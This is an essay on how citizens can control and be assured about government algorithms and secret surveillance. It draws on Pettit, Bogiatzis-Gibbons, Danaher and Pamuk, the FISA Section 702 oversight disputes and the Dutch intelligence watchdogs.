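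Citizens can also have control without accountability. Suppose voters decide in a referendum that the benefit office may not use nationality in any score, and the office removes it from the model. The voters have changed what the state does, although no official had to justify anything. Such control is fragile, because without a forum that can question the office, voters may not notice if nationality returns to the model.

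The threat of judgement can itself control officials, because they anticipate it. Suppose a director is considering an unlawful shortcut. Let G be what she gains from it, F what she loses if a forum finds out, and q the probability that it does. The threat deters her if q × F is greater than G. If she puts the gain at 10 and the loss at 50, an audit with a one in four chance of catching her is enough, because her expected loss is 12.5, but with a one in ten chance the expected loss is only 5 and the audit doesn't deter her. Delay also weakens the threat, because a director who expects to retire before anyone investigates may treat F as almost zero.

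The threat also has to push officials in the right direction. If MPs summon the director whenever a fraudster gets through, but never when an honest family loses its money, she will lower the threshold for stopping payments. After the reports of Bulgarian gangs in 2013, Dutch officials had good reason to expect questions about missed fraud but little reason to expect any about false accusations. Parliament did steer the tax office in this way, but a parent from a sticky minority could not have put the result down to tough luck.

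Different forums may also make conflicting demands of an office, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor may praise a model because it is cheap, while a court condemns it as unlawful. The forums themselves face a problem of many hands. So many people shape a policy, and so many of them leave before it fails, that an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Responsibility is even harder to trace when three teams have built a model from ten years of other people's files. A court can avoid the difficulty by holding the whole organisation responsible, which may get the mother her money. But this will do little to change how individuals behave if they expect never to answer for their own decisions.

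### Weak and strong democratic control

In *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that holding individuals to account will not be enough to control AI. Accountability comes too late for people a system has already harmed, and it misses harm that no single decision causes. In one American welfare programme, the authorities withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system, but the social workers did not regain the skills and role they had lost to automation. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also argues that professional bodies and committees that set technical standards can't make up for these shortcomings, because they leave questions of value to experts and interest groups.

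The alternative is democratic control, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes in a weak and a strong form. Weak control covers only the state's own AI and has three conditions:

- citizens know that each system exists, what it is for and what it can do;
- the state uses it under valid laws that voters can influence through fair elections;
- an authority independent of the executive supervises it.

The second condition rules out much current practice. To buy a fraud model, a benefit office would need a law that allows it to use predictions to detect fraud. A general need for tools to do its job would justify buying word-processing software, but not a fraud model. Minor systems would need less specific permission.

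The third condition draws on Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who became the Republic of China's first president in 1912. Sun wanted a separate "control" branch of government that could censure and impeach officials. He did not trust the legislature with these powers, because it might use them too often against a president from another party and never against one from its own. Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, which also audits the government and can demand corrections. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that a similar body could restrict an AI system, require changes to it or stop its use. Countries that do not want to rewrite their constitutions could instead create an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be dismissed only for good cause.

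The name "weak" is misleading, since according to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, probably no existing system of government meets the standard. It still falls short of Pettit's conditions because it guarantees voters only influence. Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges the problem that arises when both parties in a two-party democracy favour spying on the same minority. Elections may then be free but give that minority no choice. An independent supervisor can make the state obey the law, but if the law allows the spying, a court with a constitution to enforce may be the only body that can help.

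Strong control covers all consequential AI, including private systems, and gives a say to the people those systems affect. It rests on the philosopher Carol Gould's idea that people develop themselves through activities they share with others, and are free only if they help decide how those activities are run. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes from Gould a list of five kinds of control over technology. The public would rarely exercise most of them directly, so strong control does not require a vote on every technical detail.

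| Kind of control | What it would cover in a benefit office | Would the public hold it under strong control? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Running the model on a claim | Generally not |
| Tactical | Which staff use it, where and how | Sometimes |
| Design | How accurate the model must be | Generally not directly |
| Regulatory | What anyone may and may not use it for | Yes |
| Production | Whether anyone may build such a model | Rarely, as with autonomous weapons |

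Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that democratic control need not stifle innovation, because states have long balanced technical progress against other goals and the public would set limits without guiding each technical choice. Another objection, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons credits partly to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, is that new democratic bodies would compete with parliaments and courts, or know too little to control anything. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that a statute can limit what such a body does and how long it exists, and that its members can question experts who disagree with one another. The members would decide which values matter, not which measure of accuracy to use.

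The remaining objection is that private systems belong to their owners, and that the state exceeds its rightful power by interfering with them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that many people help to produce AI, often with public subsidies and freely shared software, so no company can claim it as entirely the product of its own labour. The same is true of most property, including houses on public roads, so this argument supports some regulation but does little to settle how much.

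None of this applies to a government's own fraud model, which only the state owns. Weak control is therefore much easier to defend, and it is all citizens need to control the state's use of AI, with one exception. Voters can't judge a government sensibly if the private systems that choose their news do it badly, so some control over those systems may be necessary for elections to work at all.

### Good results that citizens cannot follow

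Suppose that a fraud model makes fewer mistakes than any caseworker, but nobody can explain its scores to the people it affects. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that such systems threaten the legitimacy of government even if they work well. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure what people can do and understand. He separates a worry about hiddenness, that the state secretly collects our data, from a worry about opacity, that we cannot understand how it reaches decisions about us. His argument concerns opacity:

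1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher modelled this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. If some people know better than others which policies work, and results are what make government legitimate, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a government must justify its decisions in terms that citizens can accept, and "the experts know best" is not such a justification. Telling citizens that a model makes the best decisions fails for the same reason.

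Danaher thinks citizens need to know more about a system than its general purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders. A state that uses force against its citizens must treat them as equals, so they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system relies on, though not every detail of its workings. He doubts that governments will manage this, because secrecy laws protect many systems, machine learning produces rules that are hard to interpret, and programmers build new systems on top of old ones until no one person understands the whole.

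The philosopher Cristina Lafont made a similar case in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), though not about algorithms. She holds that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. She criticises proposals that would have citizens defer blindly to a majority, to experts or to a randomly chosen panel. Deferring blindly to an algorithm is the same kind of shortcut. The mother may get the correct payment every month, but if she cannot ask for the reasons behind it or dispute them, she is obeying a rule on trust.

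Danaher thinks legitimacy depends partly on results, so he does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. An algorithm that finds tax evaders can help raise money for hospitals, and a carefully designed one may be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces. Good results count in an algorithm's favour, but they are not enough to make it legitimate, much as an accurate confession would not excuse torture.

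The argument's first step is doubtful because people accept many public decisions that they don't understand. Few people who drive over a bridge could follow the engineers' calculations. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, offers a better account, in which opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this account, opacity is acceptable in a program that plans the routes of rubbish lorries, but not in one that stops benefit payments if the mother has a right to contest the decision and opacity prevents her from doing so.

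According to the reply, algorithmic decision-makers also do not seem to be bound by such duties in the same way as humans are. That may be true where an algorithm really governs, but a benefit office is still bound by its duties whatever software it buys.

### Do voters control policy at all?

A sceptic may find this discussion naive. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that there is no popular will for governments to carry out. In his view, democracy is a method by which politicians compete for votes and the winners decide. He thought that voters, having chosen a government, should let it govern until the next election. Many political scientists still define democracy by competitive elections alone.

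Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels gave the sceptics evidence in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a group or party, often adopt its opinions, and punish governments for things that no government controls. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they say cost President Wilson votes in the beach towns. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined every fatal shark attack in American history and found little systematic evidence that they affected votes, which weakens the example. The broader finding that most voters know little about policy is much harder to dispute.

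The benefit scandals also support the sceptics. Australians re-elected their government while Robodebt was still running, and the Dutch prime minister's party came first in an election two months after his cabinet resigned over the childcare affair. Voters may have had good reasons to care more about other things, but an election gives them only one choice to express all their views. It seems unfair to demand that voters control a fraud model if they don't control tax policy or hospital funding.

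Pettit rejects the purely electoral definition of democracy. The Greek word meant that ordinary people had power, and Athens, which filled most offices by lottery, was considered a model of it. If the aim is for citizens to have power, elections are one means among several. In Australia, people who contested the debts in court achieved what an election had not. Contesting a decision is a form of public control when citizens can start the process and their representatives have set the standard. Both conditions held here, since the claimants began the lawsuit and the judges applied a law that an elected parliament had passed. That is a reply to a sceptic who might object that judges are not the people and that such lawsuits amount to government by lawyers.

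The objection about fairness has more force against Danaher and Lafont. Requiring every algorithmic decision to be understandable to citizens would hold software to a standard that human government has never met. Hardly anybody understands the tax code, and when a caseworker refuses a claim on a hunch, her suspicion may be no easier to explain than a neural network's output.

A weaker demand is that citizens should have at least as much control over a decision when an algorithm makes or shapes it as they should have when people make it alone. For a benefit office this would require:

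- elected representatives who have approved the purpose and the main trade-offs, and can end the system;
- people outside the office, acting for citizens, who can examine the system and get it changed;
- an effective way for each claimant to contest a refusal.

Most voters could then ignore the model most of the time, as long as some people noticed when it went wrong and could raise the alarm. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz observed in 1984 that the US Congress often oversees agencies this way, relying on complaints as a fire brigade relies on alarms instead of patrolling the streets. This arrangement can work even when voters know little about policy, but it fails if officials block complaints.

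Keeping the same degree of control may still take more work when there is an algorithm. If 500 caseworkers handle 200 claims each and one of them distrusts people with foreign names, her prejudice affects 200 claims, and colleagues may notice that her refusals look odd. The same bias in a single model affects all 100,000 claims, and there are no colleagues' results to compare with the model's. Choices that a minister would once have had to announce as policy, such as how many honest families to investigate for each fraudster, can also be made in a settings file without any announcement. An office that tests its model for bias and publishes its thresholds is therefore replacing checks that the software removed, rather than meeting a higher standard than before.

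### Who counts as the public?

Every version of the demand assumes some group of people who ought to have control. For Pettit, they are the state's adult, able-minded, more or less permanently resident members, though he sets aside the hard question of who belongs among them. He notes that residents who are citizens of another country are formally free to leave, so in a sense the state does not hold monopoly power over them. But this freedom can be worth very little. A Bulgarian mother who had worked in Rotterdam for 15 years could have escaped the Dutch tax office only by giving up her job and taking her children out of school.

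Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the wider principle that people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should control it. This would include the Bulgarian mother. Some versions may also include the children who go without when the office stops a payment, though Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that organisations would sometimes have to speak for them. But the principle has no obvious limit, since the fraud model affects claimants, their landlords, the office's staff and every taxpayer. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken literally, the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because we cannot know whom a decision will affect until we have settled the agenda.

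Bogiatzis-Gibbons limits the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because states make and enforce the laws, they will not give votes to foreigners on any large scale, and a separate electorate for each algorithm would be unmanageable. Parliament could keep the general decisions, while the people most affected by a particular kind of system would have a say in its rules, with more weight for those who have more to lose.

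This still leaves out people whom a state watches abroad or turns away at its border. Algorithms make them easier to reach, since an agency can score a million foreign travellers before any of them leaves home. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state which forcibly keeps people out owes a democratic justification to them as well as to its own citizens, because both are subject to its coercion. David Miller replied that a border normally does not coerce people in this sense, because it prevents them from doing one thing but leaves them free to do others, such as going to another country. His reply fits a tourist whom one country refuses a visa, but it is much less convincing for a refugee who has nowhere else to go, or for someone whose name one agency passes to forty others.

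Pettit's distinction between selecting rulers and contesting their decisions suggests what states could offer people who cannot vote in their elections. A foreign traveller has a weak claim to help choose the American government, but a much stronger claim to learn that an algorithm has flagged her and to dispute the flag, through a lawyer or a campaigning organisation, before somebody who can remove it. Weizman, who had no vote in American elections, was not given a reason he could answer at the embassy in London.

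## Why must citizens be assured, and what if a programme is secret?

Before June 2013, few Americans knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was collecting records of their phone calls in bulk. A court had approved the programme in secret, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. The public found out when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave NSA documents to journalists. Defenders of the programme could say that citizens had controlled it through people who acted for them, but critics replied that citizens couldn't control a programme they didn't know about.

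### From unequal knowledge to assurance

Robbins sided with the critics in an article written with the philosopher Adam Henschke in 2017, which became a chapter of the thesis. It concerns bulk data collection, in which an agency knowingly gathers the data of many people who are not its targets. If an agency collects one terrorist leader's emails, that is targeted collection. If it collects everything that people send into or out of Syria, that is bulk collection, because most Syrians have nothing to do with terrorism. The argument has four steps:

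1. A liberal democratic state is legitimate only if it represents the will of its citizens, who can withdraw their support if it does not.
2. Citizens cannot know when to withdraw support if they do not know what the state is doing in their name.
3. Bulk data collection tells the state far more about its citizens, while they learn no more about the state.
4. The state must therefore ensure that it represents its citizens, and also assure them that it does.

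Ensuring means making the state act as its citizens want, while assuring means giving citizens good grounds to know that it does. Robbins and Henschke accept that the state can ensure this by informing people who act for citizens, and give the American surveillance court as an example. But nobody can be assured on someone else's behalf, because assurance depends on what citizens themselves have grounds to believe.

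The third step compares what the state knows about citizens with what they know about it, but the size of this gap matters less than whether citizens know enough to judge the state. If an agency deleted half its data, the gap would narrow, but citizens would be no better able to judge the agency. The state's knowledge is also dangerous in itself, because a government can use it against the people who would organise opposition.

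Citizens' ignorance of what an agency does can cause harm even if the agency behaves well. The agency has less reason to keep behaving well if nobody would notice a change, and ignorance also affects how citizens act.

### Chilling effects

A policy has a chilling effect when it deters people from lawful activities it was not aimed at. For example, a student might avoid reading about a banned group because she fears an algorithm will misclassify her interest. Robbins and Henschke cite a 2015 Pew Research Center survey as evidence that a quarter of Americans had changed their behaviour because of government surveillance. Pew's figure was a quarter of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, or 22% of all adults, and it included people who had changed their use of technology only "somewhat". The survey also relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which people often remember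 badly.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured behaviour directly by counting visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Visits fell abruptly after Snowden's disclosures. More recent evidence comes from a trial in Boston about the arrest and deportation of foreign students and academics who had campaigned for the Palestinians. Professors without American citizenship testified that they had stopped attending protests or had held back their writing. In September 2025 the judge, William Young, found that the government had unlawfully chilled their speech. However, these professors feared arrest, so the case is weak evidence of how people react to surveillance alone.

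The Wikipedia study challenges the idea that transparency cures chilling effects. People read about car bombs without worrying during the years when the NSA was secretly collecting data, and stopped when they learned about the collection. Robbins and Henschke can answer that people need to learn about the limits on surveillance as well as its extent, and that the state must actually set such limits. Disclosure also let Americans do something about the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, which it would have been unlikely to do if the public had never heard of it.

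### What should the state publish?

Robbins and Henschke value transparency only as a means to representation. The state therefore need not publish everything, and should not if doing so would help terrorists. But publishing some information is not enough if citizens can't tell how officials selected it, so the state may also have to explain how it chose, prepared and redacted what it released. Robbins and Henschke derive three requirements for surveillance systems using value sensitive design, in which engineers build moral values into a technology from the start.

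A system must allow auditors to find and remove citizens' data that it has collected by accident, and to report how much there was. This may itself intrude on people's privacy, because auditors may have to examine messages closely to find out whose they are. American intelligence officials have given this reason for not estimating how many Americans' messages they collect. Auditors could limit the intrusion by examining only a random sample. If 300 of 10,000 sampled messages belonged to citizens, the true share would almost certainly be between 2.5% and 3.5%, even if the agency held a billion messages.

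The agency must also report how well the system prevents terrorism, since citizens cannot weigh security against privacy without knowing how much security they get. Someone outside the agency has to check these reports. After Snowden's disclosures, officials said the exposed programmes had helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found no case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

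Finally, the government must not let an algorithm that cannot explain its outputs decide on its own to restrict someone's rights, for instance by putting her on a no-fly list. It should publish this rule. Robbins and Henschke would allow an agency to use such an algorithm with human oversight, but the embassy officer who interviewed Weizman did not know why the algorithm had flagged him. The rule will assure people only if the person overseeing the algorithm can find out why it flagged them.

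### Judging the filters

Citizens can't examine millions of intercepted messages, but they may be able to judge how an agency selects them. Robbins proposes in another chapter that people should evaluate the filters, the rules by which an agency picks out the data it keeps.

The chapter follows an email through four stages. The agency copies it from a fibre-optic cable and stores it briefly. A computer compares it with the filters and discards it if none match. Otherwise, the agency keeps it on its servers, where an analyst may later search for it and read it. Robbins compares the brief storage to an airport conveyor belt, where security has taken your bag only once a machine diverts it to an inspector. By this standard, the agency collects only emails that match a filter, unless analysts can also search the temporary store. Documents from Snowden suggested that NSA analysts could do this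 through the XKeyscore program. In that case, Robbins argues, the agency has collected everybody's data, and only a threat from every internet user in the world could justify it.

The airport comparison is too favourable to the agency. Passengers can see the scanner, know roughly what it looks for, and get their bags back. Someone who sends an email sees nothing and has to trust that the agency deletes the copy.

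An agency needs a threat to justify a filter, and that threat may pass. Robbins imagines that British intelligence had collected all data going into and out of Ireland while the IRA was a serious danger. Once the danger had passed, the possibility that the data might be useful one day would not be a good reason to keep the filter running. Robbins therefore wants agencies to link all collected data to a particular filter, and to delete the data when that filter is no longer justified.

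This works only if people can say what the filter selects. A clerk with enough time could check by hand whether a message came from Syria. A machine-learning model trained on old terrorist messages gives people no such rule to evaluate. Its supporters might point out that models that check moles for cancer are also opaque, and that a more accurate filter would sweep in fewer innocent people. Robbins replies that terrorists, unlike cancer, adapt to avoid detection, so an agency will rarely know whether its model still works. But Robbins concedes that an opaque filter would be acceptable if it proved robust and effective, however improbable that is.

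That concession goes too far, because to judge a filter, citizens need to know whom it selects as well as how often it succeeds. A filter could find terrorists efficiently by selecting nearly everyone who attends a certain mosque, and citizens may still reasonably reject it.

Agencies can't publish every filter, since a suspect who sees his phone number on a list will buy a new phone. But they can describe filters in general terms. Parliament could debate in public whether an agency may collect all traffic from a region, while a judge or watchdog approves the particular phone numbers and addresses.

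### The German ruling on voting machines

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has set a much stricter standard for elections. In the 2005 federal election, about two million Germans voted on Nedap machines, which stored the votes only electronically. Two voters challenged this. In March 2009 the court ruled that using the machines was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge.

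The machines did not meet this standard. A voter could see that the machine had accepted her vote, but not whether it had stored the vote correctly, and polling staff could only read out its totals. The authorities had tested a sample machine, and there were rules for keeping the machines secure. The court held that such measures could not replace a check by citizens themselves, partly because one error or manipulation in the software could affect many votes. It let the election result stand, since there was no sign that anything had gone wrong. Germany may still use voting machines if people can check them independently, for example if each machine also prints a paper record that the voter can see.

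The ruling clearly shows the difference between ensuring and assuring. As far as anyone knew, the machines had counted correctly, but that was not enough for the court because ordinary voters could not know this.

Applying the rule to a fraud model would be a large step. Elections are special because citizens use them to control everything else, and because the ballot is secret, so no voter can later trace her own vote. A mother who loses her child benefit, by contrast, knows what she earned and can appeal. In 2023 the same court struck down laws in Hesse and Hamburg on police data analysis software because they set no adequate limits on when and how the police could use it. The court did not require that every citizen be able to check the analysis.

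Even so, a benefit office could do what the paper record does and let people repeat the important step without the machine. If the office refuses claims only on evidence such as payslips, the mother and a tribunal can reach their own conclusion without understanding the model. The office could also check some claims at random and publish the results. Suppose it checks 1,000 flagged claims and finds undeclared income in 300, then checks 1,000 random claims and finds it in 40. Anyone can see that the model does much better than chance, but also that the office inspected 700 honest families because of it. Citizens would still have to trust the office to count honestly, unless outsiders could watch the checks.

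A secret watch list can't pass such a test. The people on it may not know they are listed, and nobody outside the agency can repeat the selection. The voting machine ruling allows exceptions when other constitutional interests justify them, and national security might well be such an interest. But an exception wouldn't make citizens better informed, so the agency would have to assure them in some other way.

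### Explanations that leave people dependent

Governments usually promise explanations instead of checks anyone can carry out. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the two most popular kinds of explanation can make people more dependent on others.

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the result. An immigration office might tell an applicant that it would have granted her a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. This is useful, and it is easier to produce than an account of the whole model. But she does not learn why the money matters or whether the procedure is reliable, so she has to trust the office. Usually several changes would have led to another result, and whoever designs the system decides which ones she hears about.

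Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm and tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as keep the house clean, give up alcohol or move to a new home. This gives parents a way to recover their child, but it also gives the state power over how they live, and they can't argue with the algorithm as they could with a social worker.

The other approach is to publish as much as possible about the model. Pamuk thinks this gives the public too many technical details and too little information that ordinary people can interpret without experts. Those experts often come from the companies that built the system and have their own interests. Publishing the details may increase trust, but Pamuk warns that this trust may be misplaced, because a government that discloses what the public can't evaluate has not really shared any power.

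She proposes a "system-level justification" instead. Officials would publicly defend the system as a whole, explaining why they set it up to pursue a particular goal, how well it does so, and which groups gain or lose. They would have to appeal to values such as fairness, which citizens could dispute in hearings, in the press or through protests.

One of her examples is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searched foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and the government revoked the visas of students the tool flagged. From a counterfactual explanation, a student might learn that she could have kept her visa by deleting a phrase about Israel, and other students would learn to censor themselves. Full transparency might produce a list of influential phrases that nobody knows how to interpret.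 Under Pamuk's proposal, the Department would have to explain how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the tool, and how many innocent students it was prepared to expel for each real sympathiser.

Pamuk also describes how the British government used an algorithm to predict school-leaving grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Officials said they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years. People could understand that choice and see whom it had harmed, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both lost their posts. In Allegheny County, by contrast, officials published a great deal about their child welfare model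 and commissioned outside studies. Researchers still disagree about whether it treats families fairly, and Pamuk complains that the county has never publicly defended the choices behind it.

Hundreds of thousands of British students received their results on the same day and could compare them immediately, which people affected by most government algorithms can't do. Families flagged by a fraud model, for example, find out one at a time, and many will assume that they alone had bad luck. Pamuk's proposal also still requires experts. If a minister says that the model makes equally few mistakes about immigrants and natives, somebody with access to the files has to check the claim. But citizens should be able to decide for themselves, without an expert, whether it is acceptable to investigate seven honest families for every three dishonest ones.

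Her approach also suits secret programmes better than the alternatives do. A terrorist could learn from a counterfactual explanation how to get off the watch list, but would learn very little from a published balance between missed terrorists and stopped travellers.

### When is assurance justified?

A government can make people feel assured without giving them good grounds. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats a government's use of AI as delegation and identifies three reasons why citizens may lose control: they may be unable to understand the decisions, reverse the delegation, or challenge the results. In a survey experiment, people read descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and law enforcement. When the descriptions emphasised efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt that citizens had less control. When the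 descriptions emphasised the three risks, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

Survey respondents react to short descriptions, and their feelings don't show how much control they have. But the results suggest trust is a poor measure of assurance. A benefit office that advertised its fast payments and kept quiet about its dependence on a supplier could become more popular while citizens lost control over it. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger "failure by success".

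Whether a watchdog's reassuring report gives citizens good grounds for confidence depends on what the watchdog would have reported if it had found abuse. Suppose a citizen thinks there is an 80% chance that an agency obeys the law, and the watchdog then reports that it found no abuse.

| How often the watchdog clears a law-abiding agency | How often it clears an abusive agency | Chance that the agency obeys the law, after a clean report |
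|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% |

In the first row, the chance that an agency is law-abiding and cleared by the watchdog is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the chance that it is abusive and cleared is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance that a cleared agency is law-abiding is therefore 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%. In the second row, the watchdog sees little beyond what the agency chooses to show it, so its report barely changes the chance that the agency is law-abiding, even if the report is word for word the same as the one in the first row.

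Citizens who can't see the evidence therefore need to know whether the watchdog can search the agency's computers without permission, whether it has ever published critical findings, and whether the government can dismiss its members. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. A favourable report from the board after that would have been weaker evidence than its critical report of 2014.

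### Can a secret court stand in for the public?

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, does much of this work. One of its main tasks concerns Section 702, a 2008 law that lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court reviews the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching their data, and can approve these procedures for up to a year. The government does not need a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

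The agencies also receive messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search for an American's messages without a warrant. The FBI's published count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, which looked reassuring, but it rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence agencies described this increase of about a third as slight in their own report.

In August 2024 Justice Department officials discovered that the FBI had a tool for filtering search results that let agents search for Americans without anyone counting or auditing the searches. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, points out that the published count of such searches for 2024 is therefore incomplete and that nobody may ever know the true number. The published count would have fallen whether agents searched less or switched to this tool. The public could not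 tell from the count which had happened, so any confidence people drew from it was false assurance.

The department said it had shut the tool down in early 2025. In March 2026, the court found that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools, according to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center.

The court deserves some credit for objecting to the tools, since normally only the government appears before it. But it could not tell the public about its objections. The government released a redacted version of the court's March 2025 opinion that September, according to ODNI (2025), the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. Americans learned about the March 2026 opinion only because The New York Times reported on it in April (The American Prospect, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish that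 opinion by 15 May, and the administration refused, according to Wyden (2026), a letter from a Democratic senator to his colleagues. The opinion was still secret in early December.

Ron Wyden wrote that the opinion described serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. He put the details in a separate classified letter that senators could read in a secure Senate office. A senator who changed her vote after reading it could not have told her voters why. They could still have judged her by the result, but they could not have known whether her reason was good.

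Secrecy can also hide mistakes about the law. The surveillance court had repeatedly approved the phone-records collection that Snowden revealed. In 2015, after a public hearing with lawyers on both sides, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. By Robbins and Henschke's standard, the government had informed a body that acted for citizens, but this did not ensure that the programme was lawful.

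### The Dutch watchdogs

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies, neither of which is a court. The TIB, a committee of three that must include at least two experienced judges, reviews a minister's permission for intrusive methods such as hacking and bulk interception before the services may use them. If it finds the permission unlawful, the services may not go ahead. A second committee, the CTIVD, has access to the services' systems and investigates what they do.

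| | US surveillance court, under Section 702 | Dutch TIB | Dutch CTIVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | General procedures, once a year | A minister's permission for each operation | The conduct of the services |
| Can it stop something? | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes | In some cases |
| What the public sees | Redacted opinions, often months later | Annual reports | Reports on investigations, with secret parts removed |
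| Who can start a case? | The government, or a company that objects to an order | The minister | The committee itself, or someone who complains |

The right to complain has made a difference. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that the services were keeping five large datasets for too long, mostly about people who were of no interest to them. In 2022 the CTIVD agreed and ordered the services to destroy the data. Members of the public started the process and could see how it ended, although they never saw the data.

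The Dutch arrangement gives citizens better grounds for confidence, because a committee that can investigate for itself and publish bad findings is less likely to clear an abusive agency. But the arrangement still depends on the government tolerating it. In 2022 Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned over a planned law that would weaken checks before operations begin. A version of it took effect in July 2024 for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. It moved some control from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can now halt such operations already under way. That may suit fast-moving investigations, but the services may have gathered a lot of data by the time the CTIVD intervenes.

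### Voting on secret powers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that a democracy may keep some policies secret as long as citizens can openly debate the decision to keep them secret. Voters don't need to know who an agency is watching, but they should have a say in what it may do and who checks it.

Dutch voters got such a say on 21 March 2018. Parliament had passed a new intelligence act that let the services intercept internet cable traffic in bulk, and a group of students collected enough signatures to force an advisory referendum on it. Opponents, who called the act the "dragnet law", won by 49.4% to 46.5% on a turnout of just over half. The remaining ballots were blank.

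The government kept the act, which took effect on 1 May, but promised changes. The services would have to keep their data collection as targeted as possible, and ministers would have to decide each year whether the services could keep intercepted data. Parliament wrote these promises into law only in 2021. Parliament abolished advisory referendums in July 2018, although the coalition had planned this before the vote.

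In Pettit's terms, the voters had influence that pushed policy in the direction they wanted, but the government decided how far it moved. The voters could not see for themselves whether the services kept the new promises. They had to rely on the CTIVD, which warned at the end of 2018 that parts of the new system carried a high risk of unlawful conduct. Without the committee's reports, they would not have known whether their vote had changed anything in practice.

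The United States has no national referendums, but Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and every renewal has set a new expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. An expiry date helps the public because supporters of a secret power have to defend it regularly, and the power lapses if Congress does nothing. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

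Supporters of Section 702 have a serious case for renewal. Michigan Public (2026) reports a government figure that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on what agencies collect under this law. Like the claim about 50 plots, the figure comes from the people who use the power, and it measures how often they cite the information, not how much harm it prevents. Wyden and others want Congress to require a warrant before officials read Americans' messages, except in emergencies. This would not add protection for foreigners' messages.

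In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made a warrant requirement more likely. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to have the outgoing Congress renew Section 702 by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a vote before the new members arrived, because he expected them to pass "a very different 702". As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal. If it does, legislators will renew the power while the court's account of its abuse is still secret, and just before the newly elected Congress takes office.

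## Which arrangements give the public control in practice?

Most government algorithms have nothing to do with national security. A program that decides who gets a discount on an electricity bill holds few secrets that a terrorist could use, so citizens should find it easier to control than a no-fly list. Some governments publish lists of their algorithms, and others have had to hand over code or defend a system in court. Some cities ask the people affected for advice or hold a vote before the police buy new cameras. A few of these arrangements have stopped a system, while others have only made its existence public.

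### Registers

People can't object to an algorithm they have never heard of, so the Dutch government launched a public Algorithm Register in 2022. One entry describes how the health inspectorate decides which new care providers to look at first. Each provider fills in a form, and a decision tree uses the answers to set priorities. Providers can learn from the entry that an algorithm ranks them, but not where they rank.

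The Algorithm Register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Authorities had classed 41 of the systems as high-risk AI and about 650 as "impactful" algorithms. Just over half were in neither group.

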